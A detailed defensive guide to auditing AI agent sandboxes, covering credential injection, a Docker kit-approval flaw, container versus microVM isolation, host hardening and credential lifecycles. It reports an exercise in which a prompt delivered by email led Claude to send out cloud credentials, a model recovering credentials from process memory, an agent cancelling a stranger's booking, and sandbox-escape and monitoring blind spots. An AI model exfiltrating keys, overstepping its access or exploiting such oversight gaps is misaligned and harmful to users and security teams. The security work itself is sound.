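An agent that can see a key can copy it, and anyone who gets the copy can use it from another computer months later. If the agent can use the key without seeing it, it has to send each request through the host, while the sandbox is running, to a destination the proxy accepts. Within those limits, it can still do everything the key permits. With a typical GitHub token, it could overwrite a project's code or copy private code somewhere public. The same is true of the forwarded SSH agent socket, which lets programs in the sandbox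 use a private key but not read it.

In some setups, the real credential does enter the sandbox. OAuth, for example, is a sign-in method that gives a program a token after the user logs in. If the user logs in from inside a sandbox that runs a third-party agent, the real token stays in that sandbox. A configuration can also request OAuth "passthrough", which deliberately sends the real token into the sandbox.

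Docker has an experimental option, custom secrets, for services that take the key somewhere other than a header. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key wherever it appears in a request to an approved host. If the host repeats that part of the request in its reply, the agent could see the real key, so an auditor should check replies as well as requests.

### Why a model can't be the key's only protection

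In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, Claude sent out an employee's Amazon cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The prompt had arrived in an email that asked the recipient to run it. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

The 25 runs show that a single prompt can work almost every time, and an attacker needs only one. Because every run used the same prompt, the result doesn't measure how often Claude gives away credentials in general. Anthropic concludes that only limits in the environment would have stopped the attack.

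Credential injection is one such limit, but it is difficult to use with Amazon's cloud. Amazon's tools normally sign each request with the secret key instead of sending the key, so a proxy that only replaces a placeholder doesn't work. Docker's list of built-in services doesn't include Amazon's cloud. A team that needs it can use a proxy that signs requests, or give the agent temporary credentials with few permissions.

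### An approval that the proxy did not enforce

Limits in the environment can fail too. In Docker Sandboxes, a package called a kit determines which destinations receive a key. *Docker Sandbox Kit Spec* (Dupuis) describes the kit format, which combines an agent's network rules, credentials and storage. Docker supplies some kits, and other people publish their own.

Version 0.43.0, released on 15 September 2026, added an approval step for third-party kits. The first time a developer runs a kit, Docker asks which credentials the kit may use and lists the domains that would receive them. It saves the answer in `credentials.yaml`. According to Docker's documentation, Docker asks again if the kit later requests a domain that the developer hasn't approved.

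In practice, Docker Sandboxes didn't ask again when a kit's domains changed. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, by the security company's researcher Peyton Kennedy, reports that a kit could get approval legitimately and then, after an update, send the real key to an attacker. The proxy checked only that the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic, and then used whatever domains the current kit listed. Docker also says, in a description of the flaw reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), that the software recorded approved destinations but did not enforce them. An attack worked only if the developer had already approved the service and then launched the modified kit.

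*Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Kennedy demonstrated this with a dummy key and a test server on his own machine. Docker showed no new prompt, and the server received the key in readable form. The old approval still applied after he deleted the sandbox. He also found that a changed kit could add its own server to the network allowlist without a prompt, so a developer couldn't rely on the network rules to block the request.

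Some other protections worked. A third-party kit couldn't impersonate one of Docker's built-in agents, and the approval prompt still defaulted to "decline".

The flaw affected versions from 0.43.0 up to, but not including, 0.55.0, on macOS, Windows and Linux. Thirteen built-in integrations use the same code to add keys. The technology magazine PCQuest lists them as Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. Kennedy tested only Anthropic's, so the evidence that the flaw affected the other twelve is that they share its code. Nobody has established whether Docker's cloud sandboxes, which store secrets separately, had the same problem.

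As of 1 December, nobody had reported an attack that used the flaw. That is only moderately reassuring, because Docker's log listed the connection as allowed but didn't record that the proxy had added a key. A developer worried about a past theft would learn more from the provider's usage records, which might show unfamiliar requests or charges.

Kennedy and Docker also disagree about severity. On the current version of CVSS, a standard severity scale, Kennedy scores the flaw 6.9 out of 10 and Docker scores it 5.6, though both count as medium. Kennedy's score is higher because it includes harm to the provider account that the stolen key opens. That makes it more useful to an auditor, since most of the damage would occur there.

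Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, the proxy now enforces the approved destinations, with separate lists for API keys and OAuth, and treats an approval without destinations as missing. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises users to upgrade and review the approvals they have already given.

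For that review, a developer can compare the domains in `credentials.yaml` with those in each kit's `spec.yaml`. Kits that declare `schemaVersion: "1"` need a closer look because, according to Docker's documentation, they receive their credentials without approval.

Pinning a kit would also have helped. Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends pinning tools and packages to a digest, a fingerprint of their exact contents, and reviewing updates before using them. A pinned kit can't change unless someone changes the reference to it. By default, Docker accepts kits only from Docker Hub, its public library, but that doesn't protect against a bad update from a publisher the developer already trusts.

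An auditor who read only `credentials.yaml` in October would have found the correct domains and passed the sandbox, but a test with a dummy key could have found the fault.

### Where to look for credentials

The auditor starts the credential check by listing every credential the agent can see or use. Most of the places to look are inside the sandbox, but the auditor has to inspect the proxy's rules from the host.

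| Place | What to look for | Safe result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Names that suggest a key, token or password | None, or only placeholders | Remove the value from the launch configuration and inject it |
| Files | `.env` files, cloud and SSH folders, `.git/config` | No working secret in any file the agent can read | Move the secret to the host's password store; share a smaller folder |
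| Caches | Saved logins, package-manager settings, shell history | No working secret | Delete the saved login and sign in on the host |
| Process data | Secrets in the memory, settings or command lines of running programs | The agent can't inspect any program that holds a secret | Run those programs outside the sandbox |
| Metadata services | A connection to the cloud metadata address | No connection | Block the address; reduce the machine's cloud permissions |
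| Agent sockets | SSH agents and other programs that sign requests | No socket, or one that offers only the keys the task needs | Turn off forwarding, or load a separate key |
| Proxies | Every service for which the proxy adds a key | Only the services and domains the task needs | Delete unused secrets; limit the others to one sandbox |

An agent can read a secret during ordinary work. In an example from Docker's *coding agent horror stories the 29 million secret problem*, an agent has to connect a program to an outside service. It reads the project's `.env` file to find the key's name, and the working key enters its context too. Injecting credentials through the proxy doesn't prevent this if the developer also leaves a copy of the key in the project folder.

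Process data can expose secrets because a program may need a secret only briefly but keep it in memory. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, notes that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview recovered credentials from process data in several cases. CoSAI (2026) recommends that agents run as ordinary users without access to credential stores.

An auditor taking the inventory needs the highest privileges the agent can get. By default, Docker gives its agents `sudo`, the command for acting as an administrator, so a search from an ordinary account could miss secrets that the agent could read. In April 2026, the sandbox provider Daytona (2026) told customers to replace API keys they had used with sandboxes that allowed `sudo`, because of a flaw that didn't affect sandboxes without administrator rights.

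Sockets and proxies are easy to overlook because they may hold no readable secret, but they can also have flaws. Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that in version 0.42.0, one version before the approval flaw appeared, Docker repaired the relay between sockets in the virtual machine and those on the host. The auditor should therefore record the software version with the inventory.

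Docker's secret store can also be exposed inside the sandbox. On Linux machines without a password store, Docker saves secrets in a file under `~/.config/com.docker.sandboxes`, and any program that can read the file can retrieve them. A developer who mounts their home folder on such a machine would probably give the agent every stored key.

### What to record about each one

For each credential, the auditor records the owner, scope, expiry date and permitted destinations. For example, the online shop's GitHub token might belong to the shop team, allow changes to one repository, expire on 14 January and be permitted only at `api.github.com` and `github.com`. Docker's built-in GitHub service covers six domains, so the auditor would have to decide whether the agent needs the other four.

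A token's owner can change even if the token stays the same. SC Media's *Docker Hub critical vulnerability allowed token misuse* describes a flaw that Docker fixed on 30 September 2026. When someone converted a Docker Hub account into an organisation, the service reassigned the account's token to the organisation's new owner without asking that person. An attacker who had kept the token could act as the new owner. Docker found no evidence that anyone had done this, but the auditor should confirm ownership with the provider rather than rely on last year's list.

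A scope should specify whose data the credential covers as well as which operations it allows. CoSAI describes a consumer agent that used its legitimate access to a gym's booking service to cancel a stranger's reservation. No sandbox would have prevented this, because the agent had permission to contact the service and the service didn't check whose booking it was cancelling.

### Testing with marked dummy secrets

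A dummy secret is a random string that looks like a credential but gives access to nothing. The auditor puts one in a neighbouring folder on the host, another in the proxy's store, and another in the project's `.env` file if the team believes the agent can't read it. Each has a different recognisable prefix, such as `AUDIT-SHOP-ENV`, to show where a copy came from. The auditor then searches the sandbox for all of them. If the proxy's dummy turns up there, injection isn't working as described.

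Anthropic used a similar marker after its exercise. Staff had shared the malicious prompt on the company's internal Slack, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's own agents read Slack. The team added a marked string to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

To test whether the proxy withholds a key from the wrong destination, the auditor needs two servers with different domain names and a dummy key approved for only one of them. The network policy should allow both servers, because blocking the unapproved one would leave the credential rule untested. A request to the approved server should arrive with the dummy key, and a request to the other should arrive with only the placeholder.

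With a third-party kit, the auditor then edits a private copy so that it requests the unapproved domain, and creates a new sandbox. Docker should ask for approval. In an automated run, where nobody can answer, it should withhold the credential. A custom secret can't replace this test because it doesn't go through the kit's approval.

Testing an expired token requires a real one from a test account, since the provider would reject a dummy token, expired or not. The auditor sends the same request before and after the token's expiry time. The provider should accept the first request and refuse the second.

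If the second request succeeds, the proxy may have fetched a new token. Docker can retrieve secrets from a password manager or a host program, and by default it keeps each one for 55 minutes before fetching it again. To test expiry on its own, the auditor can store the token as a fixed value. If the sandbox normally renews its tokens, the record should note that their expiry doesn't limit how long the agent has access.

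To test an out-of-scope operation, the auditor can use a read-only token. Reading a file in a test repository should work, and creating one should fail with a permission error from the provider. If the service holds data for several customers, the auditor also creates a marker record in a second test account and tries to change it with the first account's token. This would reveal a fault like the one in the gym's booking service without affecting a real customer.

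### Keeping secrets out of the audit itself

Audit records must never contain secret values. A report circulates among people who don't need them, and it may outlast the sandbox by years. Anything the agent prints during the check may also go to the model's provider as part of the conversation.

In 2025, Docker fixed three problems in its desktop software that had leaked secrets into diagnostic files. Two put environment variables in log files, and the third put expired access tokens in the files that users collect for technical support.

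The auditor should therefore list names only. In the Bash shell, `compgen -e` prints the names of environment variables without their values. The command `sbx secret ls` shows the first and last few characters of each secret, so the auditor should leave that column out. If the auditor finds a working secret, the record should give its name and location, and the owner should replace it.

A useful log entry for an injected key records the time, the sandbox, the service, the destination and the fact that the proxy added a credential. Docker's log lacked that last item in the versions Kennedy studied. CoSAI also recommends an alert when the system that supplies credentials refuses a request, since a refusal may mean that an agent is testing its limits.

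### Injection, short lifetimes and narrow permissions

These measures protect against different things:

| Measure | What it limits | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Credential injection | Copying the secret from the sandbox | Use of the secret at approved destinations; faults in the proxy or its rules |
| Short-lived tokens | Use of a stolen copy after it expires | Use before expiry; continued use by an agent whose tokens renew automatically |
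| Narrow permissions | The damage that any use can do | Everything the permissions still allow |

An experiment at Stony Brook University suggests how quickly a leaked token would have to expire to prevent misuse. Over four months, Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis published 300 container images containing decoy keys. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that in the first round of 100 images, the median time to an Amazon key's first use was 51 seconds. 93% of the keys were used in under five minutes, and all of them in under 15. A token that lasted an hour would have expired too late to prevent any of those first uses.

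The OpenAI keys had a different pattern. Bots tried them soon after publication, then mostly left them alone for weeks. About a month after the last image went up, someone used one key for 143 requests in under a day and emptied its account. A token that expired after a day would have prevented that loss. Anyone could download the keys in this experiment, so a thief who steals a key from a sandbox may act more slowly or more quickly.

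Short credential lifetimes also help when one theft affects many organisations. Clubic's *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants* describes an attacker who took more than 50,000 secrets in November 2026, including login tokens for Claude Code. Repairing the servers didn't invalidate the stolen secrets, but an expiry date eventually would.

In the second round of the Stony Brook study, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used those keys to run a model. That is encouraging for narrow permissions, but the researchers think the bots could tell which keys were restricted. The bots may have moved on to easier keys, so the result doesn't show how much a determined attacker could do with a restricted key.

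Narrow permissions are the best place to start because they still apply if the proxy fails. In the Docker case, the proxy would have injected the key into a request that went to the attacker, and a short-lived key would have helped only if it expired before the attacker used it. A GitHub token limited to reading one repository would have exposed only that repository. Injection is nearly as useful as narrow permissions, since most agents never need to see the key.

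Proxies also differ in how much they check. NVIDIA says that for requests to a model, its OpenShell removes any credential the agent supplies and adds the real one itself. That would defeat an attack like the one on Cowork, where the request carried an attacker's key. NVIDIA also says OpenShell's network rules can allow one program to reach a destination without allowing every program in the sandbox to reach it. An auditor can test these claims with the same dummy keys.

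Anthropic's Claude Cowork combines these measures. The user's credentials stay in the host's password store, and the virtual machine gets a token that has fewer permissions and lasts for one session. Anthropic can cancel that token without affecting the user's own login. Code in the virtual machine might still copy the token, but it would be much less useful than the user's own credentials.

Docker users can do something similar by creating a separate, limited key for each project. Secrets are available to every sandbox by default, so the developer has to add `--sandbox` and the sandbox's name when storing a key to restrict it to that sandbox. The developer then has more keys to manage, and some services don't offer permissions narrow enough to make this worthwhile. For those services, a spending limit on the account may be the only way to cap the loss.

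## Access to the host: comparing containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines

Credential injection protects a real key by keeping it on the host, but this works only as long as the agent can't reach the host. The proxy that filters the sandbox's traffic and the log that records it are protected only under the same condition. How hard the host is to reach depends on the engine (the software that separates the sandbox from the host) and its configuration.

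### Where each design draws the boundary

A system call is a program's request to a kernel, and Linux has more than 400 kinds. The three common sandbox designs differ in which kernel handles these calls.

The host's kernel handles system calls from a program in a container. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* explains that namespaces (a Linux feature) limit what the program can see, and that a system-call filter can refuse some of those calls.

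A user-space kernel, such as gVisor, which Dyff uses, is an ordinary program that does a kernel's job. An attacker would usually have to defeat that program before attacking the host's kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in claude.ai, its chat service.

In a virtual machine, a separate guest kernel handles the sandboxed program's system calls. The host still supplies the virtual disk and network card, so the relevant flaws are in the hypervisor and the code that emulates those devices. Products for AI agents often use microVMs, which leave out most of the hardware that an ordinary virtual machine emulates.

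### Five products on one server

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five sandbox products on a single Linux server, each with its default settings. They ran the same small workloads in every sandbox, recorded the system calls that reached the host, and checked from inside what each sandbox revealed. They also searched public records for security flaws, updates and fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of malformed input to find bugs). Their figures date from May 2026.

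| Product and engine | Design | Kinds of host system call, heavier workload | Host details leaked, of 28 checks | Flaws published in 24 months (escapes) | Engine version | Public fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis, Cloud Hypervisor | microVM | 8 | 1 | 2 (1) | Unchanged for 471 days | Tests exist, but the project only compiles them |
| e2b, Firecracker | microVM | 13 | 0 | 2 (2) | Unchanged for 399 days if self-hosted | None |
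| microsandbox, libkrun | microVM | 25 | 0 | 0 | Updated every 1–3 months | None |
| gVisor, runsc | User-space kernel | 41 | 2 | 3 (0) | Current | Continuous |
| Daytona, runc | Container | 62 | 10 | 4 (4) | Current | Two narrow tests |

The system-call column closely reflects how each design works. A microVM's guest kernel handles most requests itself, so few kinds reach the host, while a container passes them all through. Allowing fewer system calls limits which parts of the host's kernel an agent can reach, but those parts can still have flaws. Firecracker's filter allows only 55 system calls, the fewest the study measured, yet both of Firecracker's published flaws could still let something cross to the host.

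In another attack-surface test, which is harder to interpret, Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked from inside each sandbox for 14 kernel features that past attacks have relied on. They could reach 5 in gVisor, 7 in e2b, 11 in microsandbox, 11 in Daytona and 12 in arrakis. Arrakis, which has the worst score, is a microVM, although they say that every architectural measure clearly separates the designs. The equal scores for Daytona and microsandbox are also misleading, because the features in Daytona belong to the host's kernel, while most of those in microsandbox belong to the guest's, where a successful attack would still leave the agent inside the virtual machine.

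The leaks matter more for secrecy than for escape. Daytona revealed the serial numbers of the host's disks, which would identify the machine even after someone rebuilt its software. gVisor revealed the host's total memory and hardware product name. On a rented cloud machine, that name can identify the provider. AISI's agent used this sort of clue to work out who was testing it.

### Why a count of flaws can mislead

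No one has published a flaw in libkrun, but that may be because few people have looked. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public fuzzing or academic study of it, so they left it out of their ranking on flaws.

The study's "escape" label covers both actual and potential escapes. All four runc flaws crossed the boundary, and three of them, published together in November 2025, repeated a pattern from earlier years. The Cloud Hypervisor flaw and one of the Firecracker flaws are potential escapes, for which the study found no complete published attack.

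The Linux kernel has the larger number, with about 3,500 published flaws in the same two years. Its developers assign CVE numbers freely, so the total overstates the danger. Still, a container is exposed to every kernel flaw that an ordinary program on the host could trigger. A virtual machine would usually confine the effects of such a flaw to the guest, and gVisor would block most of these flaws. The kernel flaw that crossed between containers in Red Hat's test fits this pattern.

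Cloud Hypervisor's escape flaw is a good argument for fuzzing. The flaw was in the virtual disk code, which already had a fuzzing test. The project checked that the test compiled but never ran it, and an outside researcher found the flaw by hand.

### Old engines in new products

Fixes for runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor almost always came out on the day the flaw was announced. The delays came from the products that use these engines. arrakis had stayed on one version of Cloud Hypervisor while 12 newer ones came out, two of which fixed serious flaws. The self-hosted version of e2b had gone at least 44 days without the fix for a potential escape. Outsiders couldn't tell which version e2b's cloud service was running.

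gVisor has a different problem. Its developers repair flaws first and announce them later, by 165 to 458 days for the four recent ones. A team that installs every release gets the fix long before anyone publishes the flaw. A team that updates only when a security scanner raises an alert could run for more than a year with a flaw that the developers had already repaired.

A sandbox with a strong design can be less fully patched than one with a weak design. In May, Daytona had every published runc fix, while arrakis lacked two important fixes for its engine. This doesn't show that Daytona is harder to escape from, because a new kernel flaw could still allow an escape. The study involved no attacks on the products and has no evidence on whether that risk is greater than the risk from arrakis's missing fixes.

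The study also can't show whether a team's own sandbox is safe. It assumes one organisation running untrusted code on its own machine, so it doesn't cover services where strangers share a host. It leaves network rules and the handling of secrets to later work. A sandbox's safety can even depend on how it was installed. Andronchik and Lokhmakov at first concluded that Daytona would never receive three of the runc fixes, because Ubuntu had declined to add them to its standard package. They reversed this finding after checking Daytona's instructions, which install Docker's own copy of runc. Anyone who had used Ubuntu's package instead would still have the flaws.

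### Which limits survive an agent with administrator rights

A virtual machine usually enforces some limits from inside the guest, and an agent that becomes administrator there can remove many of them. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine. Two work outside the guest kernel and would survive an agent with full control of the guest. The guest enforces the other four, which Anthropic deliberately keeps minimal because the outer two provide most of the isolation. Consistent with this, Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* found no firewall rules in the guest and concluded that the isolation came mainly from the virtual machine's boundary.

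Most virtual machines divide their limits in a similar way:

| Limit | Where it works | If the agent becomes administrator in the guest |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user account for each session | Guest | No longer protects anything |
| System-call filter on the agent's commands | Guest | The agent can run commands without it |
| Firewall or proxy in the virtual machine | Guest | The agent can change or stop it |
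| List of folders the host shares | Host | Holds, but everything on the list is open |
| Proxy on the host | Host | Holds |
| Share of memory and processor | Host | Holds |

The fourth row describes the failure that Accomplish AI found in July. The hypervisor worked as configured, but Cowork's list included the Mac's whole disk. The guest enforced the rule that reserved the disk for its administrator, so the rule failed once code in the guest used a known kernel flaw to become administrator.

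According to The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026), Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users were affected. The researchers don't think faster patching would solve the problem, because similar flaws regularly appear in this part of the Linux kernel. They are probably right, since updating the guest's kernel closes one route to administrator rights, while removing the disk from the share makes those rights much less useful.

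An auditor should therefore assume that the agent already has administrator rights in the guest, and repeat the file and network tests from an administrator account where the product allows it. This is easy in Docker Sandboxes, which gives agents those rights from the start. Where the product doesn't allow it, the auditor can review the settings and count only the limits enforced from outside the guest. Cowork's cloud sessions have such a limit on network access, because Anthropic sends all their traffic through a proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure or bypass.

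### The host check

SandboxEscapeBench, which tests agents in deliberately flawed containers, has shown that frontier models can find common container misconfigurations. In the host check, auditors look for these misconfigurations before an agent can find them.

The auditor first confirms which design is running, since a launch script that should use gVisor may start an ordinary container without warning. Running `uname -r` in the sandbox and on the host prints each kernel's version. In the study, Daytona's version matched the host's, gVisor's ended in `-gvisor`, and the microVMs had versions of their own. If the version in a supposed virtual machine matches the host's, the auditor should investigate further, although both kernels could happen to be the same version.

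The design determines where to read the other settings. A container's processes are also processes on the host, so their status files show the real limits. In gVisor or a virtual machine, the same files describe only the inner kernel, so the auditor also has to examine the engine's own process on the host.

The safe values below apply to a Docker container on Linux. Many come from a hardened example in Anthropic's deployment guide. "Inspect" means the output of `docker inspect` when run on the host.

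| Item | Safe value | Where to read it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | `false` | `Privileged` in Inspect | Recreate the container without `--privileged` |
| Capabilities, the separate powers of a Linux administrator | None | `CapBnd` in `/proc/self/status` is all zeros | Add `--cap-drop ALL`; return only what the task needs |
| User identity | An ordinary user | `id -u` doesn't print 0 | Add `--user 1000:1000` |
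| Gaining new privileges | Blocked | `NoNewPrivs` in `/proc/self/status` is 1 | Add `--security-opt no-new-privileges` |
| Host namespaces | None shared | `PidMode`, `NetworkMode` and `IpcMode` in Inspect; none is `host` | Remove the option that shares them |
| Engine control socket | Absent | Mount list; search for `docker.sock` and `containerd.sock` | Remove the mount; give the agent a separate engine in a virtual machine |
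| Devices and GPUs | Basic devices only, plus any the task needs | `ls -l /dev`; `Devices` and `DeviceRequests` in Inspect | Remove `--device` or `--gpus` |
| System-call filter | On for every thread | `Seccomp` is 2 in `/proc/<pid>/task/*/status` on the host | Remove `seccomp=unconfined` |
| Patch level | Latest security release | `uname -r`; the engine's version; any version fixed in a configuration file | Update, restart the host, recreate the sandbox |
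| Memory, processor, processes | A number, not `max` | `memory.max`, `cpu.max` and `pids.max` in the container's control-group folder | Add `--memory 2g --cpus 2 --pids-limit 100`, adjusted to the task |
| Disk | A fixed size for every writable area | `df -h` in the sandbox | Add `--read-only` and temporary folders with a size limit |

Privileged mode comes first because it undoes the protections in several of the other rows. It gives the container nearly all the administrator's powers and access to the host's devices, and it turns off Docker's usual system-call filter. In May, Daytona's software always started its containers this way, and a customer could change that only by editing the source code. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that this choice blocked four of the seven extra protections they tried to plan for. An auditor who finds a setting like this in a product, rather than in the team's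 own configuration, may have to replace the product or put it inside a virtual machine.

`CapBnd` is a better guide to capabilities than `CapEff` because it shows all the capabilities that a process in the container can get. `CapEff` is normally all zeros for an ordinary user's processes, even if an administrator in the same container could have every capability.

User identity matters on the host as well as inside the sandbox. In a container, the file `/proc/self/uid_map` shows how user IDs inside map to those on the host. If its first two numbers are both 0, root in the container is also root on the host, which Docker's `--userns-remap` setting corrects. The engine should also have few rights on the host. In the study, all five products ran their engine process as root on the host by default, so an agent that took over the engine could start with far more access than the engine needed.

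The filter check covers every thread, the parallel strands of work in one process, because checking only the main thread can give the wrong result. Andronchik and Lokhmakov at first checked only Cloud Hypervisor's main thread, which had no filter, and recorded the protection as missing, although the other 32 threads had filters.

Devices are easy to overlook because people rarely think of them as files, though Linux presents them that way. arrakis gave ordinary programs in the guest access to `/dev/kvm`, which is used to create virtual machines. Few agents need it. A GPU is harder to refuse because some tasks require one. In a container, the agent's code communicates directly with the host kernel's GPU driver, which is large and complicated. Running GPU work on a separate machine that holds no other projects or credentials limits what a driver flaw could expose.

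An audit of patch levels also covers the program that starts the sandbox. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574* (2026) describes a flaw in Anthropic's desktop app, which didn't check the contents of Cowork's virtual disk before booting from it. Malicious software already on the Mac could alter the disk and run its own code in every later session, with access to the user's shared folders. An auditor who checked only the kernels would have missed the flaw, which is fixed in versions of the app later than 1.2278.0.

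### Testing the resource limits

Resource limits stop an agent from exhausting the host, whether through an attack or a badly written loop. An overloaded host can lose the logs and alerts that the rest of the audit relies on. A virtual machine normally gets a fixed share of the host's resources, while a container can use all of them unless someone sets a limit. Pluto Security found that Cowork's virtual machine had four processor cores, 4 GB of memory and a 10 GB system disk.

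A test of a resource limit should be harmless even if the limit is missing. If the limit is 100 processes, the auditor can start 10 that only sleep, as the positive control, and then try to start 120. The sandbox should refuse some of the 120. If it allows them all, the auditor has found a fault, and the host has only run some extra idle processes for a minute. To test the memory limit, the auditor can run a program that tries to allocate slightly more than the limit on a machine with plenty to spare, and the kernel should stop it. To test the disk limit, the auditor can try to write one file slightly larger than the temporary folder's capacity.

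### What stronger isolation costs

Anthropic estimates that gVisor adds almost no time to pure calculation, makes simple system calls take about twice as long, and can slow programs that constantly open and close files by a factor of 10 to 200. Installing packages and building software open and close many files, so gVisor may slow a coding agent more than a data-analysis agent. Some programs also fail because gVisor doesn't support every system call.

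Slow startup is less of a problem for microVMs than it was for earlier virtual machines. Anthropic says that Firecracker starts one in under 125 milliseconds, with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Reliability can be a bigger problem. In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran in the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the user couldn't ask Claude what was wrong. Anthropic moved the agent to the host and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some need to work with programs on the host.

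Anthropic says that moving the agent out of the virtual machine had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still limits the code. That is fair for shell commands, but the new design runs more software with the user's access. In the first design, no process outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant an exception. An auditor has to check the software outside separately because the virtual machine's settings don't limit it.

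Virtual machines hide the agent's processes from endpoint security software, which many companies install to watch the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. This is the drawback that companies notice last. On a container host, the software can detect the agent's processes because they are ordinary host processes, but with a virtual machine it detects only the hypervisor. Docker lists this as a feature, since processes in one sandbox are invisible to the host and to other sandboxes. It also means that malware could run in the guest without alerting the security team.

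Anthropic lets Cowork administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A team that controls its own virtual machines can install monitoring in the guest, though an agent with administrator rights could turn it off. Network traffic is easier to watch because it has to leave the virtual machine. Unusual transfers alerted AISI's security team in July. Changes to shared folders are also visible from the host.

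To find out what the security team would see, the auditor can run a harmless program with an unusual name in the sandbox, create a file in the shared folder and send one request to the auditor's own server. The auditor also runs the same program on the host as a positive control, then asks the team what it saw and when. If the program in the sandbox shows up only in the next day's log export, the team should either send the guest's logs to an outside server during the session or plan to respond a day late.

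## Why guidance treats credentials and data as lifecycle risks

The checks so far examine a sandbox on the day of the audit, but credentials and data can create risks before and after that day. A token can enter the sandbox's template before any agent starts, and a copy can still work months after someone deletes the sandbox. A lifecycle risk is one that changes as people create, use, store and remove something.

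### NVIDIA's nine controls

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* comes from the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. It focuses mainly on prompt injection through material a coding agent reads, such as a pull request or a reply from an MCP server. The team calls three controls mandatory and recommends six more.

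| Control | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known destinations | Mandatory | Prevents data theft and remote control of the machine |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Protects files that host programs run later |
| Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory | Protects hooks, skills and MCP settings, which often run outside the sandbox |
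| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Hides secrets and details of the host |
| Run the whole code editor, and everything it starts, in the sandbox | Recommended | Covers hooks and helper programs |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Protects the host from kernel flaws |
| Ask the user about every exception, every time | Recommended | Prevents an old approval from covering a later attack |
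| Inject only the secrets that the task needs | Recommended | Limits what a hijacked agent can use |
| Manage the sandbox's lifetime | Recommended | Prevents a build-up of code, secrets and files |

"Mandatory" is the team's own label. No one enforces it, and NVIDIA tells readers to adapt the controls to their own tolerance for risk.

Several of the controls limit how long access lasts. NVIDIA suggests that a sandbox should ideally be able to read files outside it only during startup. It should also start with few or no credentials. A program called a broker can then issue short-lived tokens on request to give each task the access it needs.

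NVIDIA also objects to saved approvals. A user might allow one legitimate edit to `~/.zshrc`, a file of commands that runs whenever a terminal opens. If the software saves that approval, a later malicious edit needs no new one. The Docker flaw was similar because an old approval outlasted the sandbox and covered domains the developer had never seen.

The mandatory controls are a sensible place to start, because a network block can stop a theft whatever the sandbox contains. But network blocks can fail, as OpenAI's did, so a team whose sandboxes hold customer data or working keys for weeks should probably treat the last two rows of the table as mandatory too.

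### What an old sandbox collects

NVIDIA argues that a long-running sandbox accumulates downloaded software, generated scripts, saved credentials and files from earlier projects. Suppose a developer uses one virtual machine for an online shop in March, a payroll system in April and a website in May. A malicious README in the website's repository then takes control of the agent. The agent may find the shop's token and the payroll records, whereas in a new sandbox it could read only the website's files.

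An attack is no more likely to start in an old sandbox than in a new one, but a successful attack there exposes more credentials and data. Leftover tools can also help the attack go further.

To prevent this, NVIDIA says a team can create a sandbox for one task or command and destroy it afterwards, or rebuild the sandbox on a schedule, such as weekly for a virtual machine. If a sandbox takes in one new secret each working day, a weekly rebuild keeps the total to five. Without a rebuild, it would hold about 250 after a year. Rebuilding takes time, so NVIDIA leaves the schedule to each organisation.

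NVIDIA offers no measurements of how much real sandboxes collect, but the July break-in at Hugging Face shows how much one compromise can expose when credentials are stored together. According to Docker, the attack exposed a single production secret that contained 136 keys. The secret belonged to a company's production system, but the same reasoning applies to sandboxes.

Stopping a sandbox may not clear anything. In Docker's product, installed packages, configuration changes and files inside the virtual machine survive a stop and restart, and only removing the sandbox deletes them. An auditor can test this by leaving a marker file in the virtual machine, restarting the sandbox and searching for the file. The search should find it, which shows that the search works. The auditor then removes the sandbox, creates another and repeats the search, which should no longer find the file.

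### One token and one customer file

Suppose the shop's developer asks an agent to fix a bug that affects only certain orders. The agent needs a GitHub token to download a private library, and it needs `orders.csv`, which contains customers' names and addresses. An auditor can trace both by using a dummy token with a recognisable prefix and a test version of the file that includes an invented customer with an unusual name. The revocation test needs a real token from a test account.

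| Stage | Possible exposure | Check | Evidence of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image building | The token stays in the image; the file enters with the project folder | Search every layer and the build history for the markers | No match in the rebuilt image; the old image is gone from every store |
| Start-up | The sandbox inherits other credentials; a mount includes other customer files | List variable names and mounted files before the agent starts | A new start shows only the approved token and file |
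| Use | The agent copies the token into a script, or customer records into a test | Search the project, temporary folders and Git history | No match in any of them |
| Caching | A package manager saves the token; another tool keeps part of the file | Search caches in the sandbox, on the host and in shared services | No match after clearing, including from a second sandbox |
| Logging | An error message prints the token or a customer's address | Search local logs, central logs and saved conversations | No match, or a deletion date for each remaining copy |
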